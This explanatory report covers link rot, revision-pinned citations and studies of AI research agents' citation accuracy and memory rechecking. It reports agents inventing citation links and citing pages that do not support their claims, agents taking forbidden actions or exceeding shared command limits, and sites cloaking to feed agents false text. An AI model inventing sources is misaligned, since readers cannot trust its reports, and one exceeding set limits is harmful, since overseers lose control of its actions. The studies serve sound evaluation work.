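Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, published in May 2024, examined link rot on the wider web using a sample of just under a million pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of them were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and about a fifth of those from 2021. In Wikipedia's reference lists, 11% of links no longer worked. Pew counted only pages that had disappeared, so a page whose text had been completely replaced still counted as accessible.

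Other samples give very different rates. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) checked links to data and methods in research papers, and found problems with around 15% of those from 2011 but under 5% of those from 2021. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) found that about 65% of 27.3 million addresses dating from 1996 to 2021 were dead in 2023.

Saved copies make up for some of the loss. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved more than a trillion web pages in its Wayback Machine. Its report *Gone but Not Forgotten* (April 2026) describes a check of Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses, of which 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of the dead ones, so about 10% of all the addresses were dead and had no copy there. The check did not look at what the copies contained.

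These studies cover the public web. Company wikis may lose fewer pages, but people edit them constantly, so drift is probably the greater risk for an agent that cites one.

### Links that name a revision

The simplest remedy is to link to a specific revision. Wikipedia provides a permanent link for every saved version of a page, and GitHub can link to a file as of a particular commit. Anyone who follows a link to revision 41 of the refund policy sees the $200 limit, even if the page has changed since.

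Some links that look permanent identify only the item, not a specific version of it. A link to a Slack message or a GitHub comment keeps working after an edit, but it leads to the edited text. Even a link to a specific revision can fail if an administrator deletes the revision or the reader doesn't have permission to view it. MediaWiki also fills in shared templates with their current text when it displays an old revision, so if the refund limit came from a template, the link to revision 41 might show the new limit.

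People also often use the wrong kind of link. *Persistent URIs Must Be Used To Be Persistent* (Klein, 2016) found that many references to academic papers gave the paper's current web address even though a permanent identifier existed. An agent could easily make the same mistake by copying the URL from the browser's address bar. It is safer for the tool that fetches the page to return the revision link along with the text.

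### Recording the words and the time

A revision link identifies the page but not the sentence. The Web Annotation Data Model, which W3C published in 2017, was designed for attaching comments to parts of web pages, and it also suits citations. It describes a cited passage in three parts:

- The source is the page's address.
- The selector identifies the passage. One kind stores the exact words and a little of the text before and after them, which helps when the same words appear twice.
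- The state identifies the version. It can hold the time for which the citation applies and a link to a saved copy.

A reader can use the quoted words to check whether the sentence was in revision 41 and whether it is still on the page. A match does not prove the rule still applies. If the finance manager had left the $200 sentence alone and added "this policy ended in May" at the top, the quotation would still match.

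A reader can use the recorded time with Memento, a method for requesting a web page as it stood on a given date. The IETF published it in 2013 as RFC 7089. The reader's software sends the page's address and a time to a service called a TimeGate, which directs the software to a saved version and reports that version's date. Some scholarly tools use Memento, and an extension adds it to MediaWiki.

A wiki and a web archive can give different answers to the same request. Let t be the requested time, t(r) the time when someone saved revision r, and t(m) the time when an archive captured copy m. A wiki with a complete history can return the revision that was current:

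the r with the largest t(r) such that t(r) ≤ t

An archive has only the copies it happened to capture, and typically returns the nearest:

the m with the smallest |t(m) − t|

Suppose an archive captured the refund page at 9:30 and 10:03. The agent read the page at 10:00, so a reader asks the archive for a copy from that time. The nearest copy is from 10:03 and already has the $100 limit. Unless the reader noticed the copy's timestamp, they would wrongly conclude that the agent had made a mistake. Citing a revision number avoids this problem.

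### Citing a search result

Agents also cite things that have no page or revision. An agent might report that 37 tickets about late refunds were open that morning, based on a search that would give a different number by the afternoon.

In 2015, the Research Data Alliance, an international group that promotes data sharing, published 14 recommendations on citing data that changes. Under these recommendations, the database keeps old values and records the time of every change. When someone cites a result, the software stores the query, the time it ran and a hash of the result, and gives the stored query a permanent identifier. A reader can later run the same query on the data as it stood then and use the hash to check that the result is the same.

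Recording a search and the time it was run takes much less space than saving a copy of every result, but it works only if the system keeps its history. Jira Cloud's history tab, for example, omits edits to comments, so a reader could not use it to repeat a search of comments as they stood last Tuesday. The agent's software would have to save the search result.

### A citation for revision 41

These published parts fit together in one citation. The page number, date and wording below are invented.

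| Part | In the example | What a reader can check | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision link | Page 8812, revision 41 | Whether that revision gives a $200 limit | The link leads to revision 42, which gives $100 |
| Quoted words | "up to $200", after "may refund" and before "without asking" | Which sentence the agent used, and whether it is still there | The reader has to guess which sentence supports the claim |
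| Time of reading | 3 March 2026, 10:00 UTC | Whether revision 41 was current when the agent read it | The reader can't tell whether the agent used an old revision or someone edited the page afterwards |
| Saved copy | The tool's output, in the company's log | What the agent received, even if the wiki deletes revision 41 | After a deletion, there is nothing to compare with the claim |
| Content hash | SHA-256 value of that output | Whether the saved copy is still the same | Someone could change the copy unnoticed |
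| Link to the live page | Page 8812 | What the policy says now | The reader may follow an expired rule |

The first part comes from the wiki. W3C's model can record the quoted words, the time and the saved copy, and the Research Data Alliance recommends the hash. The last part serves a different purpose. Columbia Journalism Review advises journalists to choose between a live link, which lets readers explore further, and a frozen copy of what the author saw. An agent's citation can easily include both.

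The hash has to cover a clearly defined text. Tools often convert a web page to plain text before the model sees it, so a hash of the tool's output won't match the wiki's own hash of revision 41.

In the refund example, this citation would show that the agent quoted the policy correctly. Together with the page history, it would show that revision 42 had replaced the policy three minutes before the agent paid.

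The full citation is too long to print after every sentence, so the agent could show readers just the page's title and revision number, with a link to the rest. A log that saves copies of old tickets also contains customers' personal details, so it needs the same access restrictions as the tickets.

### How accurate are the citations agents give now?

Most published tests cover research agents, which search the public web and write reports with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links from ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% did not work. The researchers then looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine. If it had a copy, they counted the link as stale, and otherwise as invented:

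invented links = failed links − failed links with an archived copy

By this measure, 3–13% of all links were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its failed links pointed to real pages that had since disappeared.

The rule counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. This could cause many errors. In Pew's general sample, where every page had once existed, the Wayback Machine had copies of only about half of the dead ones. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still regard their figures as lower bounds. The evidence of invention is much stronger for four of the OpenAI models, because none of their roughly 110 combined failed links had an archived copy. If these had been real pages, the archive would probably have saved some of them.

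Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

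A link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. They checked whether each link worked, then used another model to judge whether the page was relevant and supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
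|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The gap between the first and last columns is worrying because people who click on a citation and find a relevant page may not read any further. Letting agents do more research made the problem worse. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that makes only two calls probably cites few pages, so the 79% and 80% figures may rest on small samples.

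The scoring is also strict. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and a claim fails if the judge is uncertain. Some failures may therefore be sentences the agent never meant to attribute to that page. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested, which date from early 2026 or before.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looked for the source of such errors in three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Most of the agents made many citation mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did much better. The researchers tried telling the coordinating agent not to use uncited information, and replacing agents' notes with the original passages. Both changes keep each claim closer to its source text. The benchmark *ReportBench* (2025) also distinguishes between claims that depart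 from a real source and sources that do not exist.

### Do these tests record the revision?

Rao and colleagues tested only whether links worked, and Onweller and colleagues downloaded each cited page again for scoring. Neither group describes keeping the version of a page that the agent read.

Let c be the agent's claim, a the text it read and e the text the evaluator downloaded later. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent cited honestly needs to ask:

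does a support c?

The test asks instead:

does e support c?

If someone edits a page after an agent reads it, a later test can misjudge the agent's claim. Suppose revision 41 gives a limit of $200, and an edit changes it to $100 before a test at 10:03. An agent that correctly reported $200 from revision 41 would fail, while one that misread it as $100 would pass. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that pages may change, but they did not measure how often this affected a score. Edits are unlikely to explain most of the unsupported claims if the scoring followed soon after the research. They would matter much more in a test on frequently edited wikis or in an audit a year later.

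The software that runs an agent already has the text that the tool returned. It could save that text and let the model cite it by a short label, which the software would replace with the full citation. The model would then have no chance to invent an address. Onweller and colleagues mention a similar feature from Anthropic, which returns the exact character positions of the cited passage in a document. These positions show where the passage is in the developer's copy, which someone still has to keep.

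### When people and agents see different text

A web server can respond differently to each request, so two readers can get different text from the same address at the same moment. Sites usually do this for innocent reasons, such as adapting a page to the reader's language or location, hiding a restricted passage, or sending programs a simpler version without menus. But a dishonest operator could detect an agent's requests and send it false information, while people who check the link see an ordinary page. Search engines call this cloaking and penalise sites for it.

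Rao and colleagues found that many sites treat programs differently. In one of their tests, 6.6–17.0% of links, depending on the model, returned a message refusing access, and many of these pages belonged to academic publishers. When the researchers opened such links in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages were available. These sites refused openly, so the figures do not measure how often sites secretly send agents different text.

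A revision number does not help if the server sends two versions of the same revision. The saved copy is then the best evidence of what the agent received. With W3C's model, the agent can also record details of its request, such as the language and format it asked for, so that a reader can try to repeat it. The agent's software could also fetch the page again as an ordinary browser and compare the two copies. Comparing the cited passage is better than comparing the whole page, because advertisements and dates often differ for harmless reasons. A copy in a web archive can't prove what the agent received, because it shows only what the server sent to the archive's crawler, the program that collects pages.

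### Publishers that block web archives

A copy in the agent's own log also requires readers to trust whoever runs the agent. If the agent quotes a news article and the publisher later rewrites it, a copy held by an independent archive is more convincing. Courts and journalists already use such copies as evidence, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*.

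These copies are becoming harder to get. In January, Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), a newsletter about journalism, listed The Guardian, The New York Times and the Financial Times among publishers that block or limit the Internet Archive. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that told at least one of the archive's crawlers to stay away. USA Today Co. owned 87% of them. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that by May, Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the archive's access. The two counts cover different groups of sites, so comparing them does not show how much blocking has grown.

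The publishers mainly worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without permission or payment. A spokesperson for the Times said AI companies were using its archived articles to compete with it directly. The Guardian's Robert Hahn was most concerned about the archive's API, which offers a large, well-organised store of text. The Guardian had not documented any AI company collecting its pages this way, and called its limits a precaution.

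Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, because the archive works to prevent large-scale copying. The publishers' fear has some basis, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis cited by The Next Web found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets. But blocking the archive's crawlers also removes the independent record of later edits. Fortune (2026) points out that publishers can keep their own archives, but a third party's copy is better for holding them to account when they revise a story.

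Blocking also makes citations harder to test. If a publisher that blocks the archive deletes an article the archive never saved, Rao and colleagues' method would count a genuine link to that article as invented. The Techdirt writer uses an AI tool to check articles against their sources, and says the tool increasingly reports that it cannot open those sources.

An agent can still cite a blocked publisher by giving a short quotation and the time of reading, and keeping a private copy. The agent's operator could send the copy's hash to an independent time-stamping service, which would not need to see or republish the article. The timestamp would show that the copy existed by that time and had not changed since, but not that the publisher ever published that text.

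## When should an agent check a source again, and does it choose the right ones?

A citation to a specific revision, such as revision 41, helps an agent check its source only if the agent follows it. An agent may inherit hundreds of notes from earlier sessions, each linked to its source record. It can't check every source before every action, so it has to choose which ones to check. In the most detailed experiments so far, agents usually didn't check the outdated note.

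Reasoning longer is no substitute for checking the source again. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave GPT-6 Sol logs of 60 events in which three teams changed, reverted and restored a shared setting, and asked which revision was current. The model got all 40 tasks right when it could see the whole log. When Heng hid the last event, three answers were possible, and the model got only 12 to 17 right, about as many as guessing would. Longer reasoning, a second agent acting as verifier and a majority vote over five answers made no clear difference. Adding one sentence that stated the current revision brought the score back to 40.

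In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the revision from just before the hidden event in 76 of 80 tasks, as if nothing had happened since. Similarly, an agent that hasn't reread a wiki page doesn't know whether it has changed.

### Six notes, two checks and a withdrawn ban

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied supersession, the replacement of one authoritative record by a newer one on the same question. Let S₀ be the record a note came from and S₁ a newer record on the same question. Then:

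current(S₀) = S₁ if S₁ has superseded S₀, and S₀ otherwise

A note is stale if its claim has been withdrawn in the current record. Its link to S₀ is still correct because the note came from there, so accurate provenance can lead to an outdated source.

In the main experiment, an agent runs growth experiments for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line notes. One note, written on day 31, says a discount brought in 31% more accounts but hurt renewals, and that the company should not repeat it. On day 68, a newer record withdraws this ban, but nobody updates the note. On day 76, the agent learns that some business figures are falling. It makes a provisional plan and chooses up to two notes to check. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide what to do. If it chose to check the discount note, it has already seen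 both the old and new records.

Six Claude and GPT-5.6 models checked the discount note in 20.1% of episodes in the main run and 23.1% in a repeat with new wording. Checking two notes at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the note with neutral text, the agents checked it in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. Agents apparently see a note that firmly rules something out as settled, although the experiment doesn't establish why they skipped it.

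When the newer record had withdrawn the ban, agents followed the outdated note in 77.3% of episodes in the main run. The figure was 74.7% in both the repeat and a second story about choosing a supplier. In the main run, all 32 agents that checked the note, and so saw the newer record, followed that record, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't check.

Following an outdated ban usually means missing an opportunity, but breaking a current one can do more damage. In the experiment, when the ban was still in force but the note didn't mention it, agents took the forbidden action in 32 of 150 episodes.

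Timing may explain part of the failure. On day 76, no agent in the outdated-ban episodes planned to use the discount, so checking other notes was reasonable. The discount became attractive only on day 79, when the agents could no longer check anything. In real work, an agent could often check again at that point.

### What one redirected check changed

To find out how much these choices mattered, Nakayashiki had the software replace one of the agent's two checks with a check of the outdated note, so the agent still saw the same number of records. The table shows how often its decision then followed the current record.

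| Run | Agent's own checks | One check redirected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Supplier story, first version | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Supplier story, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Discount story, conditions run in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 80.7 |
| Discount story, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

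The first supplier story mistakenly gave the company three days to change supplier, although a new supplier needed six weeks according to the record. Most of the agents that saw the new record and still refused to switch mentioned the deadline, and the gain rose once the story was consistent.

Redirecting a check to some other note gained only 7.3 points, which could be chance, so seeing an extra record was not enough by itself. When the ban was still in force and the archive confirmed it, redirecting the check changed decisions by at most 2 points in the first four runs. The gain also depended on how often a model failed to check the note. In the main run, Claude Opus 5 never checked it and gained 88 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually checked it and gained 16.

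This experiment measures how much the agents lost by choosing badly what to check, but it doesn't provide a fix. The software could redirect the check only because the experimenter knew which note was out of date, and a company that knew this could just correct the note.

### A sentence that helped, and a date that didn't

Nakayashiki also tried two kinds of help that don't require knowing the answer. The first was a freshness cue, which put the date of the latest source record beside every note. Three of the six notes were older than their latest source record. With the cue, agents checked the discount note 4 points less often and followed the current record in their decisions 4 points less often, but both differences could be chance. The dates showed which sources had changed but not which change mattered, and agents shifted some of their checks to another note whose source had also changed.

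The second was a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit or ban on an action the agent could take. In this test, three notes stated limits, and one of those was out of date. The number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar instruction to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

This is an impressive result for a one-sentence rule, but the setup made success easier. Agents had two checks and only three notes stated limits, so an agent that followed the rule and picked among those three at random would find the outdated one two times in three. When agents had only one check, they chose the outdated note in 43.7% of episodes, against 33% by chance, and two of the six models did worse than chance. The rule led agents to check notes about limits, but there is little sign that it helped them tell an outdated limit from a current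 one.

The outdated ban also happened to be on the tempting action. Nakayashiki warns that when the outdated ban is on a different action, agents may verify several valid limits and still miss the outdated one. The rule also doesn't cover permissions. A note saying that customers may return opened items states no limit, so an agent following the rule might never check whether the company still accepts them.

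Allowing more checks also helped. Agents reached the discount note in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Random choice would have reached it in 16.7%, 33.3%, 50.0% and 66.7%. With four checks, redirecting one of them added only 10.7 points. But four checks cover most of a six-note store, and the study didn't test larger stores, where an agent could check only a small fraction of its notes.

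These experiments used two scripted stories, and the same author wrote the outdated records and ran all the replications. They show what happens when a ban goes out of date, but not how often that happens in a real company. If limits rarely change, it may make sense for an agent to use its checks elsewhere. The archive also made checking unusually easy, because it returned the replacement along with the original. On a company wiki, the new policy may be on a new page that the old page doesn't mention.

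The wording of the instruction also matters. In a follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki put the instruction in the store of notes itself. One version gave only the ID of the note to check. Another described the note as one that could overturn a course the agent was not planning to take. On six models, the description led agents to the right note 35 percentage points more often than the ID did. On nine others, the difference was 7.2 points, which did not meet the standard set in advance.

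Claude Opus 5 followed the description in all 40 episodes and the bare ID in none. When the instruction contained both, it checked the right note in 2 of 40. Adding a line approving the instruction restored the effect, so the model may have discounted an unexplained command among its notes, though the study gives no cause. On Claude Fable 5.1, the description moved final decisions away from the current record, so a company would need to test such an instruction again whenever it changed models.

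### Age, confidence and track record

Other evidence also suggests that age is a weak guide to what needs checking. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) tested agents in simulated worlds that changed while the agents worked. Each check took a step that the agent could have used for its task. In a world of tools that depended on one another, agents that used a score to choose their checks ended with correct beliefs about 43.1% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for agents that checked at regular intervals.

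The score combined a fact's importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since the last check, and the model's uncertainty. Removing importance lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and removing the connection to the next action lowered it by 12.1, but removing the time since the last check lowered it by only 2.6. Removing the model's uncertainty made the agent 5.8 points more accurate about its world, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

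Another option is to trust a saved answer until it starts to fail. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, examined systems that add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure. An answer that has been right a hundred times can then fail many times before the system drops it. Suppose an edit lowers a saved answer's reliability from 95% to 75%. To detect this as quickly as possible, one failure should count for about as much as seven successes:

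ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) ÷ ln(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 6.8

On questions about facts that had changed, simple counters served 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as the researchers' method, which weighted failures in this way and also tested each saved answer before relying on it. Both methods need a person or program to judge whether an answer was right. This is easy for code with tests, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed for weeks.

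### Updating the notes instead

An agent would need fewer checks if its notes were updated whenever their sources changed. Software could overwrite an old fact when a new one arrives, but it must first detect that both are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete played for. When the store kept every version, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of the test queries. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of queries, but the old version was still in the top five for 97%. One of the two models that answered from these results did worse with the sorting than without it.

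When every statement used a person's full name, overwriting old facts put the current fact first for 97.2% of queries. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Looser matching of names raised it to 71.4%. People often use short forms in tickets and comments, so the lower figures are probably closer to what a shared record would produce. *PACMI*, a 2026 proposal, would also invalidate notes that depend on an outdated one, which would address the problem Concord left open.

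Training may help models keep better notes. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) had models read conversations one session at a time, keep notes of at most 300 characters, and then use only those notes to answer questions about facts that had changed. GPT-5.4 got 92% right with the full conversations and 77% with only its notes. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and giving it 24 times as much space for notes did not improve its score. That comparison used only 25 questions.

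Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it when its final answer gave the current value. On real conversations it had not seen in training, its score rose from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78 (9.0% to 16.7%). Patel treats this as evidence that the skill can be trained, but the evidence is thin because it rests on one training run and six more correct answers. The trained model still got five out of six questions wrong, which makes it too unreliable to pay refunds.

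It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to superseded facts. In the errors that Patel quotes, the models had lost the fact altogether. One answered that it had no information about where a user's friend had moved. Without a comparison using facts that never changed, ordinary forgetting could explain much of the gap between full conversations and notes. The training also teaches a model to record updates it receives, but not to recheck a page that someone edited without telling it.

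### Rereading at the moment of action

Software can make some of these choices for the model by checking an action's sources just before the action takes effect. Heng first tested this in a simple pipeline without AI agents. Each of eight sources fed three documents, and each document recorded the revision it came from. Between planning and the final step, one source got a new revision with the same value. Every number in the documents was still right, but three documents now cited a superseded revision.

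Checks that compared only the values let the work through in all 8 cases, as did a check that listed the affected documents during planning, before the new revision existed. Heng's own system and a conventional dependency-tracking program both reread the provenance at the final step, and both stopped the work every time, so the timing mattered more than the particular design.

Whether these cases were unsafe depends on the job. If an agent only needs the refund limit, a new revision with the same limit doesn't affect the payment, so stopping it is a false alarm. But if an auditor requires every document to cite the revision in force, the old citation is a fault even though the number is right. The company has to decide whether it needs only the right limit or also a current citation before it chooses what the software compares.

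Heng's second test used real agents on τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated phone company where the customer controls the phone and the agent controls the account. Heng added changes at awkward moments and compared ordinary checks of company policy with a system that also tracked everything the agent had read.

| What changed | Measure | Ordinary checks | Everything the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the agent had read, before it acted | Acted on the old fact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
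| Something that broke a current policy condition | Forbidden actions | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| A finished change, which someone silently undid | Average task score, out of 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the agents never reread the fact on their own but still got full marks on the benchmark, so its usual scores would not reveal this fault. The second row shows that an ordinary check is enough when it covers the condition that changed.

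The third row is a different problem, because a check before acting can't detect later events. Agents with ordinary checks treated the task as finished. Heng's system monitored the completed change and sent one notice when it no longer held, and the agent redid the work in all 15 episodes. A support agent that corrects a customer's address might likewise need to confirm later that the correction is still there.

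The system rejected no correct actions in episodes without added changes. But the tests used one model and only 12 altered tasks. Heng introduced the failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often they occur in ordinary work.

Showing an agent the current state is also less effective than having software enforce a limit. In another of Heng's tests, each team of agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Teams exceeded it in all five runs without a live count and in four of five with one. When the software refused the 21st command, no team went over.

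### What each policy costs

How much an agent should check a note depends on what it will use the note for, as well as on the note itself. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

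Let p be the chance that the note is wrong, θ the loss from acting on it if it is, κ the cost of declining to act, and c the cost of a check. If checks are always accurate, the expected costs are:

- act without checking: pθ
- check first, and decline if the note is wrong: c + pκ
- decline without checking: κ

The agent can act without checking, check first, or decline, and it should choose the option with the smallest loss. As θ grows, the loss from acting without checking increases, while the losses from the other two options stay the same. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. If checks are unreliable, then beyond some point even a reassuring result isn't enough to justify acting, and the agent should decline.

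Wang and colleagues built a guard on this principle, called AMV-Guard, and compared it with agents that never checked and agents that checked everything in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and AppWorld. They report cost in their own units and harmful actions as a share of all the cases in which the guard could act.

| Environment | Policy | Cost of checks | Harmful actions | Tasks completed |
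|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Never check | 0 | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox | Check everything | 1.976 | 23.7% | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox | Check by risk | 1.219 | 0% | 73.9% |
| AppWorld | Never check | 0 | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| AppWorld | Check everything | 5.600 | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| AppWorld | Check by risk | 2.090 | 7.9% | 28.0% |

A run could complete its task and still cause harm, so both figures can be high at once. On ToolSandbox, checking by risk used 38% fewer resources than checking everything and was also safer. Some checks there gave wrong answers or weren't available, and the guard could decline to act when uncertainty remained. On AppWorld, checking everything was slightly safer, but agents completed less than half as many tasks as with the guard. Even the guard blocked about 30% of the safe actions there.

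The zero in the table should be read with some caution. Two thirds of the actions that agents first proposed on ToolSandbox were harmful, far more than in most offices, and the environment counted only the kinds of harm the researchers had modelled. The guard also needs a reasonable estimate of θ. If a company underestimates the cost of a wrong payment, the guard will approve payments it should have checked.

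Checks at the moment of action can be much faster when ordinary software makes them. Jiang and colleagues' check before a browser action took far less time than the model's reasoning. That time can't be compared directly with Wang's units, and a quick comparison of versions does less than asking a person to confirm an address. But an agent could use both kinds of check. Its software could compare the revision of every page behind a payment just before paying, since this takes almost no time, and save slower checks for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

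Even this covers only the sources that the software is set up to read. In a simulation of 200 purchasing projects, Heng changed the rules partway through so that purchases needed new kinds of approval. Software that kept applying the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. Software that had the new rules but still read only the old fields blocked 2,618 valid purchases, because it couldn't check whether the new approvals existed.
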